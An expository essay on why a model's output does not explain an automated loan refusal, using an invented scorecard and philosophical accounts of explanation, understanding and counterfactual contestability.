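# Why a Model's Output Does Not Explain an Automated Decision, and What an Explanation Must Add

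## A loan refusal from application to answer

An automated decision is a decision about a person that follows from a computer model's result or a rule written into software, with little or no human judgement in the individual case. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) lists loans, medical treatment and the distribution of donor organs among the actual or possible uses of such decisions. Lending is one of the oldest. In 1997 the OCC, a US federal bank regulator, wrote that the first credit scoring models had appeared more than fifty years earlier. By then, banks used them for credit cards, instalment loans, mortgages and small-business credit.

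People usually want to know why a lender turned them down. The explanation the lender could give depends on what happened between the application and the refusal letter, including the choices that people at the lender or its suppliers made at several points.

### From the form to the letter

The applicant first fills in a form. Fair4All Finance's *Credit Risk Lending Policy* (2024), a guide for small and medium-sized British lenders, lists the usual contents: age, income, employment, dependants, housing, regular spending, and the amount, term and purpose of the loan. Some lenders then reject applicants who are too young or live abroad, to avoid paying for the next step.

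The lender searches the applicant's record at a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. A British credit report covers six years of loans, arrears, insolvencies and court judgments over debt, and it also lists searches by other lenders. The records can be wrong or incomplete, which makes the score less accurate. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of an American bank supervisor's manual whose text dates from 2007, gives the example of a bank that does not report the limit on a customer's credit card. The model may use the highest balance she has ever drawn instead, so she appears to have used far more of her credit than she has.

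The lender, or the bureau on its behalf, now runs these facts through a model to get a score. The simplest common model is a scorecard, which gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. According to the FDIC, a modeller builds one from a sample of past customers, normally at least 1,000 whose accounts went well and 1,000 whose accounts went badly, plus about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the modeller must make assumptions about them. The modeller then uses statistical analysis to reduce what may be hundreds of characteristics to a small group that best separates good accounts from bad, and sets the points for each possible answer.

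Somebody has to decide what "bad" means before any of this can start. The OCC describes application scoring as applying "the bank's definition of good and bad accounts", and definitions vary a good deal. A common one, which Fair4All Finance recommends as a starting point, counts a loan as bad if the borrower falls three or more months behind within the first twelve months. The period may be six months for small short-term loans and two or three years for mortgages. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, describes two models from the credit bureau Equifax, where they work. One predicts whether a person will be at least 120 days late on any kind of loan within two years; the other predicts 90 days' lateness on car loans to people with weak credit records. A low score therefore means only that, among past borrowers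 with similar records, a larger share fell behind by a set number of days within a set period.

Modellers have just as much freedom in choosing the data. For the first of those models, the Equifax team began with 538 characteristics, picked fifty as candidates and kept thirty. Lawmakers forbid lenders to use some characteristics, such as race, but leave most of the selection to the modeller.

To decide whom to refuse, the lender needs a cutoff as well as a score. The cutoff is the lowest score at which it approves a loan, and the lender can set it by working out when lending loses money. For example, a lender might earn £100 on an average good loan and lose £400 on an average bad one. If a share *b* of a group's loans go bad, the lender makes an average of 100(1 − *b*) − 400*b* pounds per loan, which is zero when *b* is 0.2. It therefore loses money on any group in which more than one loan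 in five goes bad.

In Fair4All Finance's second example, the same calculations leave the lender a choice of cutoff. The lender loses money on groups with a bad rate above 7.5 percent and wants no more than 5 percent of all its loans to go bad. Past borrowers with scores from 668 to 722 had a bad rate of 7.4 percent, and those with scores from 593 to 667 had a bad rate of 9.2 percent. To make the most profit, the lender would set its cutoff at 668. If it accepts everyone from 593 upwards, its overall bad rate is still only 4.4 percent, and the guide suggests that a community lender might do this for the social benefit. A tenth of the borrowers in the example score between the two cutoffs. An applicant who scores 600 would be refused with a cutoff of 668 but accepted with a cutoff of 593, even though the model and the credit record are the same.

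Lenders also apply fixed rules alongside the score. A typical rule is to decline every bankrupt applicant, however high the score, because a general measure of risk will sometimes miss a case the lender never wants to accept. Some rules come from data and some from experience. For example, a lender that has never lent to people under 21 may exclude them because its head of credit has seen such customers default elsewhere. Other rules refer a case to a member of staff, usually because the score is close to the cutoff or the bureau has no file on the person. A rule to decline overrides a rule to refer, which overrides automatic approval. Fair4All Finance thinks a lender with several hundred loans a month and several years of records can automate most of its decisions, possibly 90 percent or more.

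The lender then sends the refusal letter. United States credit law requires lenders to state the principal reasons, meaning the few factors that did most to cause the refusal, and lenders have several methods for choosing these factors. In Britain, a customer can challenge an automated refusal, and the lender must then have a person assess the application independently.

### One invented refusal

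The example used from here on is invented, including its numbers. A bank uses a scorecard with five factors and a cutoff of 220. The applicant has two years of credit history, a card balance at 85 percent of her limit, no missed payments, an income of €30,000 and four credit applications in the past six months.

| Factor | Points available | The applicant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | Under 3 years: 20; 3 to 6 years: 35; 7 to 14 years: 50; 15 years or more: 80 | 2 years | 20 |
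| Card balance as a share of the limit | Over 75%: 15; 50 to 75%: 30; 30 to 49%: 50; under 30%: 90 | 85% | 15 |
| Missed payments in two years | None: 100; one: 50; more: 0 | None | 100 |
| Yearly income | Under €25,000: 30; from €25,000: 50; from €45,000: 75; from €70,000: 90 | €30,000 | 50 |
| Credit applications in six months | Four or more: 10; one to three: 25; none: 40 | Four | 10 |
| Total | | | 195 |

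She is 25 points short. None of the bank's fixed rules applies to her, no member of staff looks at her file, and the bank refuses the loan.

The table is simpler than most real models, though by less than one might expect. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, now publishes a score that adds up points from twelve criteria to a figure between 100 and 999. A clean payment record counts most, at 264 points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. A person with no inquiries or new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past twelve months gets 117 points. A person with one gets 82, with two 44, and with three or more none. SCHUFA also gives points for the age of the oldest bank contract, with 12 after one year, 23 after four, 49 after ten and 69 after twenty. Somebody with no bank contract gets 18, more than somebody a year into a first one.

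The published figures also reflect human choices. SCHUFA cut the weight of inquiries from 40 percent in its earlier score for banks to around 20 percent because, it said, comparison websites and online shopping had changed how people trigger them. A customer's inquiries could therefore count for about half as much, even if she paid her debts the same way as before.

People often use the following terms interchangeably, but this report gives each a fixed meaning. The *output* is what the model returns for the applicant, a score of 195. The *decision* is the bank's refusal, which follows from that score only because the bank set its cutoff at 220. A *reason* is any correct answer to her question "why?", so "your score was below our cutoff" is a reason even if it doesn't help her understand the refusal. A *cause* is something that helped bring about the refusal, such as her high card balance,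 whether or not anyone tells her about it. An *explanation* is an answer that lets her understand how or why the bank came to refuse her, well enough to act on it. A *justification* is an account of why it is acceptable for the bank to refuse her, or to apply a rule that excludes people with records like hers.

### Three sources of opacity

The applicant sees only the letter, not how the decision was made. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of this opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and models too complex for people to follow. The remedy depends on which of these keeps the applicant from understanding the refusal.

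Secrecy is the most familiar obstacle to an explanation. A company may hide its model to keep an advantage over competitors or to stop applicants from gaming it. According to Fair4All Finance, British credit bureaus give lenders the score but not the model, so a bank that relies on a bureau's score may be unable to tell a customer how the bureau arrived at it. Publishing one model doesn't end the secrecy if the company also uses others. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) describes a September 2026 report by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that SCHUFA runs other models beside its public score, including a separate one for mortgages. SCHUFA rejected the charge of opacity, according to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

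Disclosure does little for people who cannot use what a company discloses. Burrell was thinking mainly of the ability to read and write code, which most people lack, but people can also struggle with disclosures that contain no code. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) reviewed advice cases from March to May 2026 and found people whose SCHUFA scores had fallen, in some cases sharply, when the new system came in, although they could see no change in their own behaviour. Because these people had sought advice, the cases do not show how common the problem is, but they do suggest that a public points table can leave its readers puzzled. A person can use the table to check her current total, but it does not explain why an older model gave her a different one.

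Even an expert with full access to a complex model may be unable to work out why it led to a refusal. In a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of intermediate calculations, each fact affects the result by many paths and mixes with other facts along them. McBurnett and colleagues identify these many paths as the complicating factor in working out reasons for a refusal. They propose constraining the network so that each fact always pushes the score in the same direction, though Equifax sells that technique and has an interest in its success. The problem can also arise without machine learning. Fair4All Finance warns that when many simple rules overlap, a lender can struggle to determine the main reason for a refusal, and it regards more than about thirty rules as probably too many.

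The invented scorecard does not have this last difficulty. It consists of five facts and one addition, and a bank clerk could go through it with the applicant in a few minutes. If she still does not understand the refusal, difficult mathematics is not the reason.

Suppose she asks the bank why it refused her, and the bank replies, "The algorithm said no." Besold and Uckelman discuss almost the same reply. They accept that it may be a reason for the refusal, but deny that it is usually an explanation. The reply is true, since the scorecard returned 195 and the bank refuses everyone below 220. But the bank has not mentioned the five facts or the points for each, which it also has on file. What would it have to add for the applicant to understand, and why is a true answer not enough?

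## Why "the algorithm said no" does not explain the refusal

Besold and Uckelman compare the bank's reply to a mother's answer when her child asks why she can't have a second piece of candy: "Because I said so." The answer is a true reason, because the mother's word does settle the matter, but it doesn't tell the child how her mother decided. Besold and Uckelman call it an appeal to authority. Much like the child, the applicant learns that the algorithm makes the final decision at this bank, but not how it reached that decision.

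A mother usually has a reason that she keeps to herself, such as dinner in half an hour, but it is debatable whether a model can have reasons at all. Besold and Uckelman call what is missing from the bank's reply the "explanatory gap". This gap arises after the system has decided, when somebody has to communicate the decision to a person, and they think that improving the algorithm alone cannot close it. Even if the scorecard predicted repayment perfectly, the applicant would find the letter just as puzzling.

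### Five answers about a red car

Besold and Uckelman build their argument on the everyday question "Why is that car red?" They list five plausible answers and describe a setting in which someone might need each one.

| Answer | Setting in which it explains |
|---|---|
| It reflects light with wavelengths of about 625 to 740 nanometres | A physics class watches cars go by |
| Someone painted it red | Police searching for a blue car with a certain number plate find the car, and it is red |
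| No one painted it blue | A workshop has an order to turn red cars blue |
| Red is the owner's favourite colour | A dealership sells a red version of a model that usually comes in blue |
| The dealer had only red cars | People discuss the new car of somebody who usually prefers other colours |

The answers stop being useful if they are swapped. The police want to know whether they have the right car, and a true answer about which wavelengths the paint reflects doesn't tell them whether the driver had it resprayed. Besold and Uckelman argue that the difference depends on what the person asking already knows and believes, why she asks this question rather than another, and what she hopes to do with the answer. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) makes a similar point with a stolen car. Engineers who ask about the theft may want to know how the thief broke the glass, while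 a friend of the thief wants to know why he stole the car.

### Testing the bank's reply

According to Besold and Uckelman, a reason explains something to a person only if it is relevant to the purpose of her question, enables her to act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true.

Suppose the applicant asks because she still needs a loan and wants to know whether to try again. She is then asking about her record and how the bank judges it. The bank's reply is irrelevant to her decision because it covers only the last step, where a computer compared a total with a cutoff.

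The reply also fails to give the applicant the power to act. Besold and Uckelman take this condition from how scientists talk about explanatory power. A theory with more explanatory power lets scientists predict and explain things they could not before. The reply gives the applicant no such ability, so she cannot tell whether to pay down her card, wait a year, check her credit record for errors or give up.

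The scorecard shows how little the applicant learns from the refusal. It has 576 possible combinations of answers (4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3), and 251 of them add up to less than 220. The bank would give the same true reply in all 251 cases, including to some people with fifteen years of credit history and a string of missed payments. If the bank adds that the score was 195, thirteen combinations remain. The applicant already knows her own record, but she needs to know which parts of it led to the refusal, and she cannot learn that from the word "no" or from the score. Under United States credit rules, a lender cannot meet its duty to state reasons just by writing that the score was too low.

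The reply "the algorithm said no" is true, and it also identifies something that made a difference to the refusal, because the bank would have approved the loan if the score had been 220. Taylor holds that people can at least partly explain an event by identifying something without which it would not have happened. Yet Taylor considers a very similar answer, that an opaque system made the decision, clearly inadequate for most purposes. A bank can therefore name a real cause of the refusal without helping the applicant understand it.

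Besold and Uckelman set four requirements for AI systems that explain their own decisions. The first is *communicative effectiveness*, which means that the user must understand the explanation and its consequences well enough to deal with the system better afterwards. The explanation must also be *sufficiently accurate* and *sufficiently truthful*, though not perfectly so, because a simpler account may help the user more. Besold and Uckelman do not draw a sharp line between accuracy and truth. For both, they have in mind cases like a doctor sparing a patient complicated or worrying details that make no difference to her. Finally, the explanation must provide *epistemic satisfaction*, the user's feeling that her search for an explanation is over. They regard each requirement as necessary and the four together as sufficient. The bank's reply is fully accurate and truthful, but it isn't communicatively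 effective, and it is unlikely to satisfy many applicants.

### When the same reply does explain

A clerk in the bank's complaints department has to send an applicant's complaint to the member of staff who refused the loan or, if the decision was automated, to the team that reviews such decisions. She asks a colleague why the file is closed, and he answers, "The algorithm said no." For her, this is an explanation because it meets all three conditions: it is true, it is what she wanted to know, and it lets her send the file to the right desk.

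Besold and Uckelman never entirely rule out "the algorithm said no" as a reply. It fails to explain the refusal because the bank gives the applicant an answer suited to the clerk.

The applicant might also get some use out of the reply. If she suspected that the branch manager had turned her down over an old quarrel, she would learn that the manager had no part in it. In Britain, she would also learn that she can ask for a person to reassess her application. This surely lets her act in a more informed way, which complicates the verdict that the reply fails. But she has learned only who or what refused her, and therefore which procedure she can use. If the reviewer asked what she thought was wrong with the refusal, she would have nothing to say. The reply therefore fails as an answer to her question, given her purpose in asking it.

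### The realist objection

Many philosophers would deny that the asker helps determine what explains what. On a realist view, explanation is a relation between facts in the world that holds whether or not anyone asks. Besold and Uckelman use the example of Robert Nozick, who proposed a relation that holds between two truths when one correctly explains the other. Nothing explains itself, no two truths explain each other, and if X explains Y and Y explains Z, then X explains Z. These rules put truths into an order that includes explanations nobody will ever discover. Jaegwon Kim, another realist, held that one event explains another because some objective relation, such as causation, connects them.

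If they are right, the bank has explained the refusal, because the low score caused it. The applicant's card balance helped cause the low score, so by Nozick's last rule the balance also explains the refusal, but that doesn't make the score any less of an explanation.

Besold and Uckelman object that Nozick gives no argument for the relation and never specifies what sort of things it connects. They also offer counterexamples to the rules. In mathematics, the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma can each be derived from the other, and which one seems to a student to explain the other depends partly on which she learned first. In a long enough chain, each link may explain the next even though the first does not explain the last.

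A realist can fairly reply that the counterexamples concern what people find illuminating, which is not the relation Nozick was describing. Realists have never denied that people differ in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, traditional theorists such as Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon accepted that an explanation of how the sun bends starlight may enlighten a physicist and mean nothing to a layperson, but they wanted to describe a core notion of correct explanation that is the same for both. The encyclopedia also notes that supporters of hearer-relative theories tend to treat this agreed point as if it established their own view. The criticism fits Besold and Uckelman quite well.

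Even the red car is less of a problem for realists than it looks, because the five people in the table use the same words to ask different questions. Someone at the workshop asks why the car is still red rather than blue, while the person at the dealership asks why somebody would choose red for a model that usually comes in blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, once the asker states the comparison she has in mind, it may be an objective matter whether an answer accounts for it. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), David Lewis imagines being asked why he went to Melbourne rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He can answer that Monash University invited him, but not that he likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, because that would have been just as true of a trip to Oxford.

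### A true answer can still be a poor one

Lewis also shows how a realist can keep the distinction between the bank's reply and a proper explanation. In his view, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner, along with the causes of each of these, going back long before the driver was born. Nobody could give all of it, so every explanation is partial, and we can judge one by how good a part it gives the hearer.

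Lewis discusses a doctor who, when asked why opium puts a patient to sleep, replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Lewis finds a little information in this answer, even though it sounds empty. It rules out, for instance, the possibility that opium does nothing and the merchants secretly give a real sleeping drug to everyone who takes it. "The algorithm said no" is informative in the same way. It rules out a refusal based on the branch manager's grudge but leaves almost every other explanation open.

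Lewis lists seven ways an attempt to explain can go wrong, and the bank's reply goes wrong in at least three of them. It is true but weak, because it fits too many possible histories. It may tell the applicant nothing new if she had already guessed that a computer made the decision, and it isn't the kind of information she most wants. Lewis doesn't think it's worth arguing about whether such a poor attempt should be called an explanation.

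The distinction therefore survives on a realist view, although it is drawn in a different place. Besold and Uckelman would call the reply a reason that explains nothing to her. Lewis would call it a small and useless piece of a causal history. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Nozick wrote that explanation shows a thing's actual connections, while understanding "locates it in a network of possibility" by showing what it would be connected to if things were otherwise. The applicant knows one actual connection, but not what would have happened if things had been different. Kim thought it a serious mistake to leave understanding out of a theory of explanation, since people want explanations in order to understand. None of these philosophers gives the bank grounds for thinking it has told her enough.

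The choice of theory matters more when an answer suits the hearer but has nothing to do with what happened. Bas van Fraassen (1980) set out the best-known hearer-relative theory in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, where the context supplies the alternatives the asker has in mind and the kind of connection she wants. In his example, a tower's height usually explains the length of its shadow, but if the builder wanted a shadow of a certain length, van Fraassen thinks the shadow can explain the height.

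Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied that the builder's wish for a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. They also objected that van Fraassen puts no limit on what may count as a relevant connection, so by his rules the position of the planets could explain the time of somebody's death. Van Fraassen can answer that modern science recognises no such influence, but then science, rather than the hearer's interest, excludes the planets. Likewise, a loan applicant who trusts horoscopes might welcome an explanation based on the stars, but the scorecard does not include them. Her purpose can determine which of the facts behind the refusal she should hear, but it cannot add to those facts.

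### What it takes to understand why

If an explanation is an answer that lets the applicant understand, then what counts as an explanation depends on what understanding is. Alison Hills describes understanding as a kind of "cognitive control". In her example, a person can accept on somebody else's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims are connected. To understand why giving is right, Hills thinks, the person must be able to use that connection, for example to draw further conclusions. Other philosophers point to car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and predict how a change in one part will affect the rest. Stephen Grimm adds that a person who understands can also tell which changes would have no effect.

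With the bank's points table, the applicant could work out that bringing her card balance down to 40 percent of the limit would give her 35 more points and a score of 230, enough for the loan. She could also see that a pay rise to €40,000 would make no difference, because she would stay in the same income band. She could even score her brother's application. She can't work out any of this if she is told only that "the algorithm said no".

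Philosophers disagree about whether understanding takes a special ability, and Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, still counts the question among the most debated in the field. Kareem Khalifa argues that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation. Bradford Skow offers a counterexample. Someone may know that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it was in acid without understanding why it turned red, if she has no idea how acid does that. Grimm thinks Skow asks too much, because people understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, although few of them know the chemistry.

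The cook can understand her tears without knowing the mechanism because she already knows enough about onions to step away from the chopping board and to predict that the next one will also make her cry. The onion example therefore doesn't defend the bank unless the applicant has similar knowledge about the refusal. In another of Grimm's examples, somebody arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic", and that one word is enough because the others already know how traffic holds people up.

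A credit analyst who designed the scorecard and had the applicant's file open would only need to hear "the algorithm said no", because she could add up the points herself. The applicant can't work out the reasons that way, so they would naturally ask why the algorithm said no. Duncan Pritchard makes a similar observation about a person who learns that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but Pritchard would expect her to keep asking until she understands how the moon has that effect.

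The applicant may have gained a trace of understanding on Khalifa's view, but probably none on Hills's. The bank doesn't need to resolve this disagreement to find out how much she can work out from the answer, which here is almost nothing.

### How much truth an explanation needs

Besold and Uckelman think an explanation need only approximate the truth. This is one of the two weakest points in their account. Their main evidence is that twentieth-century physicists moved from Thomson's model of the atom to Rutherford's, then to Bohr's and on to others, and each model explained more than the one before. If only the strict truth could explain anything, it would make no sense to say that explanatory power increased. Newtonian mechanics still explains a great deal, although relativity has superseded it.

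Besold and Uckelman then turn to thunder, which people have put down to Zeus's thunderbolt, Thor's hammer and the drum of the Chinese god Leigong. They accept that, in the right setting, such a story can answer a hearer's question and even give her something to do, such as making a sacrifice to the god. They call these stories bad explanations because the stories are so far from the truth, but a bad explanation is still an explanation. They begin by making rough truth a condition every explanation must meet, yet here they use it only to grade explanations as better or worse, and they leave open how much truth is enough.

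That gap could seriously harm a loan applicant. A bank might write to her that she was too often late with her payments, when she has missed none, her records show none, and she has the full 100 points for that factor. The letter would be relevant to her question and would suggest a next step, asking the credit bureau to correct its records. She would then waste weeks disputing an error that the records don't contain. If "acting in a more informed way" includes being misdirected, only the condition about truth rules this letter out, so that condition can't be left vague.

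*iLLuMinaTE* is a framework for giving students feedback on their predicted performance, and its developers describe the disagreement in stark terms.

*iLLuMinaTE* (2024) distinguishes realists, who hold that a radically false statement can never be part of an explanation, from pragmatists, who hold that it can. Both *iLLuMinaTE* and *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) use mostly pragmatic theories, so the people who build systems on these theories have to decide how much falsehood they will accept.

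*Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism* sets a more exact standard, which is that an explanation should get dependency relations approximately right, meaning the ways in which one quantity varies with others. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, describes how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. By this standard, the bank may simplify by writing that a higher card balance lowers the score and leaving out the bands at 30, 50 and 75 percent. The applicant might then wrongly expect a small gain from reducing her balance from 85 to 80 percent, but she would be right about the direction of the effect. The letter about late payments fails the standard because none of her lost points depend on late payments.

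The bank also has less excuse than a physicist for giving a false explanation. Physicists used Bohr's model because they had nothing better. The bank has the scorecard, so it doesn't need to guess, though it can leave out details to make the letter easier to read.

### Who can tell whether an explanation has worked

The other weak point is Besold and Uckelman's claim that no one can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because what a person knows and believes is private. They reasonably infer that no single answer from a system will explain its decision to everybody. A letter that suits an accountant may be useless to somebody who has never heard of a credit limit.

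The claim goes too far. If it were true, Besold and Uckelman could not know that the bank's reply fails to explain the refusal to an applicant they have never met, and they could not have matched the five answers about the car to five settings. Teachers regularly find out what their students have understood by giving them a new problem. Besold and Uckelman cite a test of this kind, which requires no access to users' private thoughts. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie described "ultra-strong" machine learning, in which a system presents what it has learned so well that users perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

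Their requirement of epistemic satisfaction is harder to defend. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) favours hearer-relative theories for AI but asks why, if the only aim is to make more cancer doctors trust a system's diagnoses, we shouldn't hypnotise them. Hempel had a similar worry about science, since a poor explanation can leave people with a strong sense of having understood. Henk de Regt therefore separates the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argues that neither guarantees the other. Psychologists have found that people often think they know how a helicopter stays in the air when they don't.

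The requirement can also rule out a good explanation. An applicant might follow the whole points table, work out exactly what she would have to change, and still be dissatisfied because she has no loan. Besold and Uckelman could reply that she now wants money, not an explanation. But if she insists that she still wants an explanation, their requirement commits them to saying she hasn't had one, however well she can use what she knows. A bank has good reason to care whether its customers are satisfied, but it should not treat their satisfaction or anger as proof of whether they understand.

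Other people can judge an explanation well enough once they know what the applicant already understands and what she wants to do. If she knows what a card limit is and hopes to borrow within a year, a stranger could read the bank's letter and check whether she can work out her next step from it. The stranger needs to know her purpose because another applicant with the same score might need different facts from the same file, either to find an error in the credit record or to learn whether the bank treats people like her fairly.

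## Settling what the applicant needs the answer for

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes an applicant might have for wanting an explanation, without claiming that the list is complete. *Recourse* means being able to get a better decision later by changing something. *Contesting* means demanding that the lender review or withdraw a decision it has already made. *Justification*, in the paper's narrower sense, concerns the model as a whole and whether the lender may rely on it for everyone.

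### Who has to prove what

An applicant who wants recourse cooperates with the bank. She accepts the refusal and assumes that the bank's advice matches how its scorecard works. Neither side has to prove anything to the other, but she has to make the change. The bank needs to tell her which change would be enough, such as paying down her card. It should also tell her if it plans to replace the scorecard or raise the cutoff, because otherwise she might spend a year working towards the wrong target. Huang and Grote note that institutions can use recourse to steer people. A bank might, for instance, serve its own interests by advising her to move her card debt into one of its loans.

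An applicant who contests the refusal has interests opposed to the bank's. She suspects an error, and the bank may prefer that she not find one, since it could lose customers' trust or face a legal claim. She also carries the burden of proof, although Huang and Grote set it fairly low. She has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, but not that the bank should have lent to her. To do that, she would need the facts the bank held about her and a way to find out whether a fact that shouldn't count had affected the result. Some information could also help her without explaining the refusal. For example, if the bank admitted that its model's predictions were very uncertain for people like her, she could use the admission in her complaint.

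When the question is whether the bank should use the scorecard at all, the bank and the model's developers must show that it predicts repayment reliably and that using it is fair and legitimate. The evidence for reliability is a record of many past predictions, which few applicants could evaluate. Huang and Grote therefore propose a division of labour like the one between scientists and the public. Experts would test the model, and applicants would receive an assurance that competent people had done so to a proper standard. Huang and Grote don't say whether this makes the two sides partners or opponents, and in practice it probably depends on who pays the experts. The bank would have to tell the applicant who tested the scorecard, how well it had predicted repayment, and why it is fair to judge her by a card balance. This would not settle her own case, because even a scorecard with an excellent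 record could have scored her on somebody else's debts.

### Facts she can change and facts that should not count

Researchers often recommend counterfactual explanations for both recourse and contesting a decision. These explanations state what would have had to be different for the decision to be different, and software can produce them without anyone examining the inside of the model. Many of them are true at once, which Huang and Grote call the Rashomon problem. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €45,000, if she had had seven years of credit history, or if she had used only 40 percent of her card limit, so somebody has to choose which of these statements she hears.

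For recourse, it is best to cite a fact the applicant can change without too much trouble. To contest the decision, she needs to know about facts the lender should not use, such as her race or, in many settings, her age, which she can't change at will. Huang and Grote conclude that these two sets of facts tend not to overlap, so a lender can't expect one statement to serve both purposes.

Their argument fits discrimination better than it fits other errors. Suppose the credit bureau had no record of the applicant's true card limit, and she was using 45 percent of it. The bank should then have given her 50 points for that factor instead of 15, for a total of 230. Her card balance is now both the fact she could change and the ground for her complaint. She still needs a different answer for each purpose, because each requires a different action. If she wants the refusal withdrawn, she should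 send the bank a card statement. If the bank gives her only advice about recourse, she may spend months paying down a debt that was never too high.

A lender can also exploit its freedom to choose which explanation to give. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking" and would require the decision-maker to give whichever explanation best shows why it decided as it did. Huang and Grote think this requirement is not enough. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. Even if experience was the main reason for his rejection, or the smallest change that would have reversed it, he should still be able to contest the decision on the grounds of racial discrimination.

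### What a "what if" statement can reveal

Real cases are usually less clear than Kenji's. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for them, but every employer turned him down. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and there had been no complaints about his behaviour at work since then. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a hiring discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

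According to Huang and Grote, Behm needed a statement that he would have got an interview if he had not done badly on the personality test. If that was false, it is hard to see how he could have had a case. If it was true, he still had to show that his illness had lowered his score but had little or no bearing on the work. His job record helped with the second point. Another applicant with the same score and the same "what if" statement might have no such record, and so no grounds for a complaint.

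In simpler cases of discrimination, one statement may be enough, such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". But finding that statement can take many attempts. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, yet accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to check every combination of changes. With *n* yes-or-no characteristics there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 combinations, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

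A refusal can also be wrong because a pattern that holds for most people does not hold for one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have given him this rating if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the model's developers had good reason to include diet. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that often leaves patients with too much iron. The "what if" statement shows him which pattern to dispute, but he can dispute it only because he happens to know about iron, anaemia and his own condition.

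The loan applicant might argue in the same way if she made all four of her credit applications to compare prices for one loan. If she learned that she would have scored 225 with no applications, she would know which factor to challenge. She would have a harder task than Yaojun, however, because a lender can refuse people who would probably repay. A lender that breaks even when one loan in five goes bad will refuse a group of people of whom three-quarters would repay. She therefore has to show that she is a better risk than other people with her score, not just that she would probably have repaid.

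Huang and Grote find counterfactuals least efficient for the last kind of error they consider, faulty data or a faulty calculation. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain level, and she knows hers is already below it, she has found the error. But she finds it only if the bank happens to choose that counterfactual. Likewise, the applicant with the missing card limit would notice the mistake if the bank wrote about her card balance, but not if it wrote that she should have earned €45,000.

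Huang and Grote recommend the much simpler step of showing applicants the record on file and asking them to confirm it. They overstate its reliability when they say it guarantees that any input error will come to light, since an applicant may not remember how many times she applied for credit in six months. Aisha also couldn't learn from a correct record of her debts and income that the software divides one by the other incorrectly. Still, a bank could make this check cheaply before it refuses anyone, and the applicant would need no statistics to take part.

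### Letting applicants ask their own questions

For the other errors, Huang and Grote would let people put several "what if" questions of their own to the model, up to a limit. Behm could have asked about the personality test and then about his race, instead of being told that he would have got the job with a PhD. Employers and lenders would have less freedom to choose the answer that suits them, and applicants could use facts that only they know.

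The limit exists because answers reveal information about the model and possibly about other people. The invented scorecard has eighteen bands across its five factors, and the applicant falls into five of them. If the bank answered every question with a score, she could ask about the other thirteen bands one at a time and work out the score of every possible customer. A bank that wanted to keep its scorecard secret would have to allow fewer questions or answer only yes or no, and either restriction would make it harder for her to find an error.

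Many people also wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows more about her own life than the doctor does but doesn't know which part of it matters. Behm may not have realised that his illness had anything to do with the test. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a model card, a short document on how a model works and performs, with a summary of the features that usually matter most. They also take up Vredenburgh's proposal to provide case workers who know the law and the system and can help people choose their questions.

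The remedy would work better for faulty data than Huang and Grote suggest. The applicant with the missing card limit could prove the error with a single question, by entering her true figures and seeing that the model now approves her. The remedy would work less well where discrimination is indirect. The scorecard has no entry for age, so she can't ask what would have happened if she were older. She can ask about length of credit history, which young people have had less time to build up, and learn that seven years would have been enough. But to show that this factor treats young people unfairly, she would need results for many applicants, and the bank's answers concern only her. Huang and Grote warn against treating counterfactual explanations as an easy solution that works without such support.

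### Whether people have a right to an explanation

Case workers and query systems cost money, so it matters whether lenders have a duty to provide them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that European law already entitles people to an account of the procedure and principles behind certain automated decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether people also have a moral right to an explanation.

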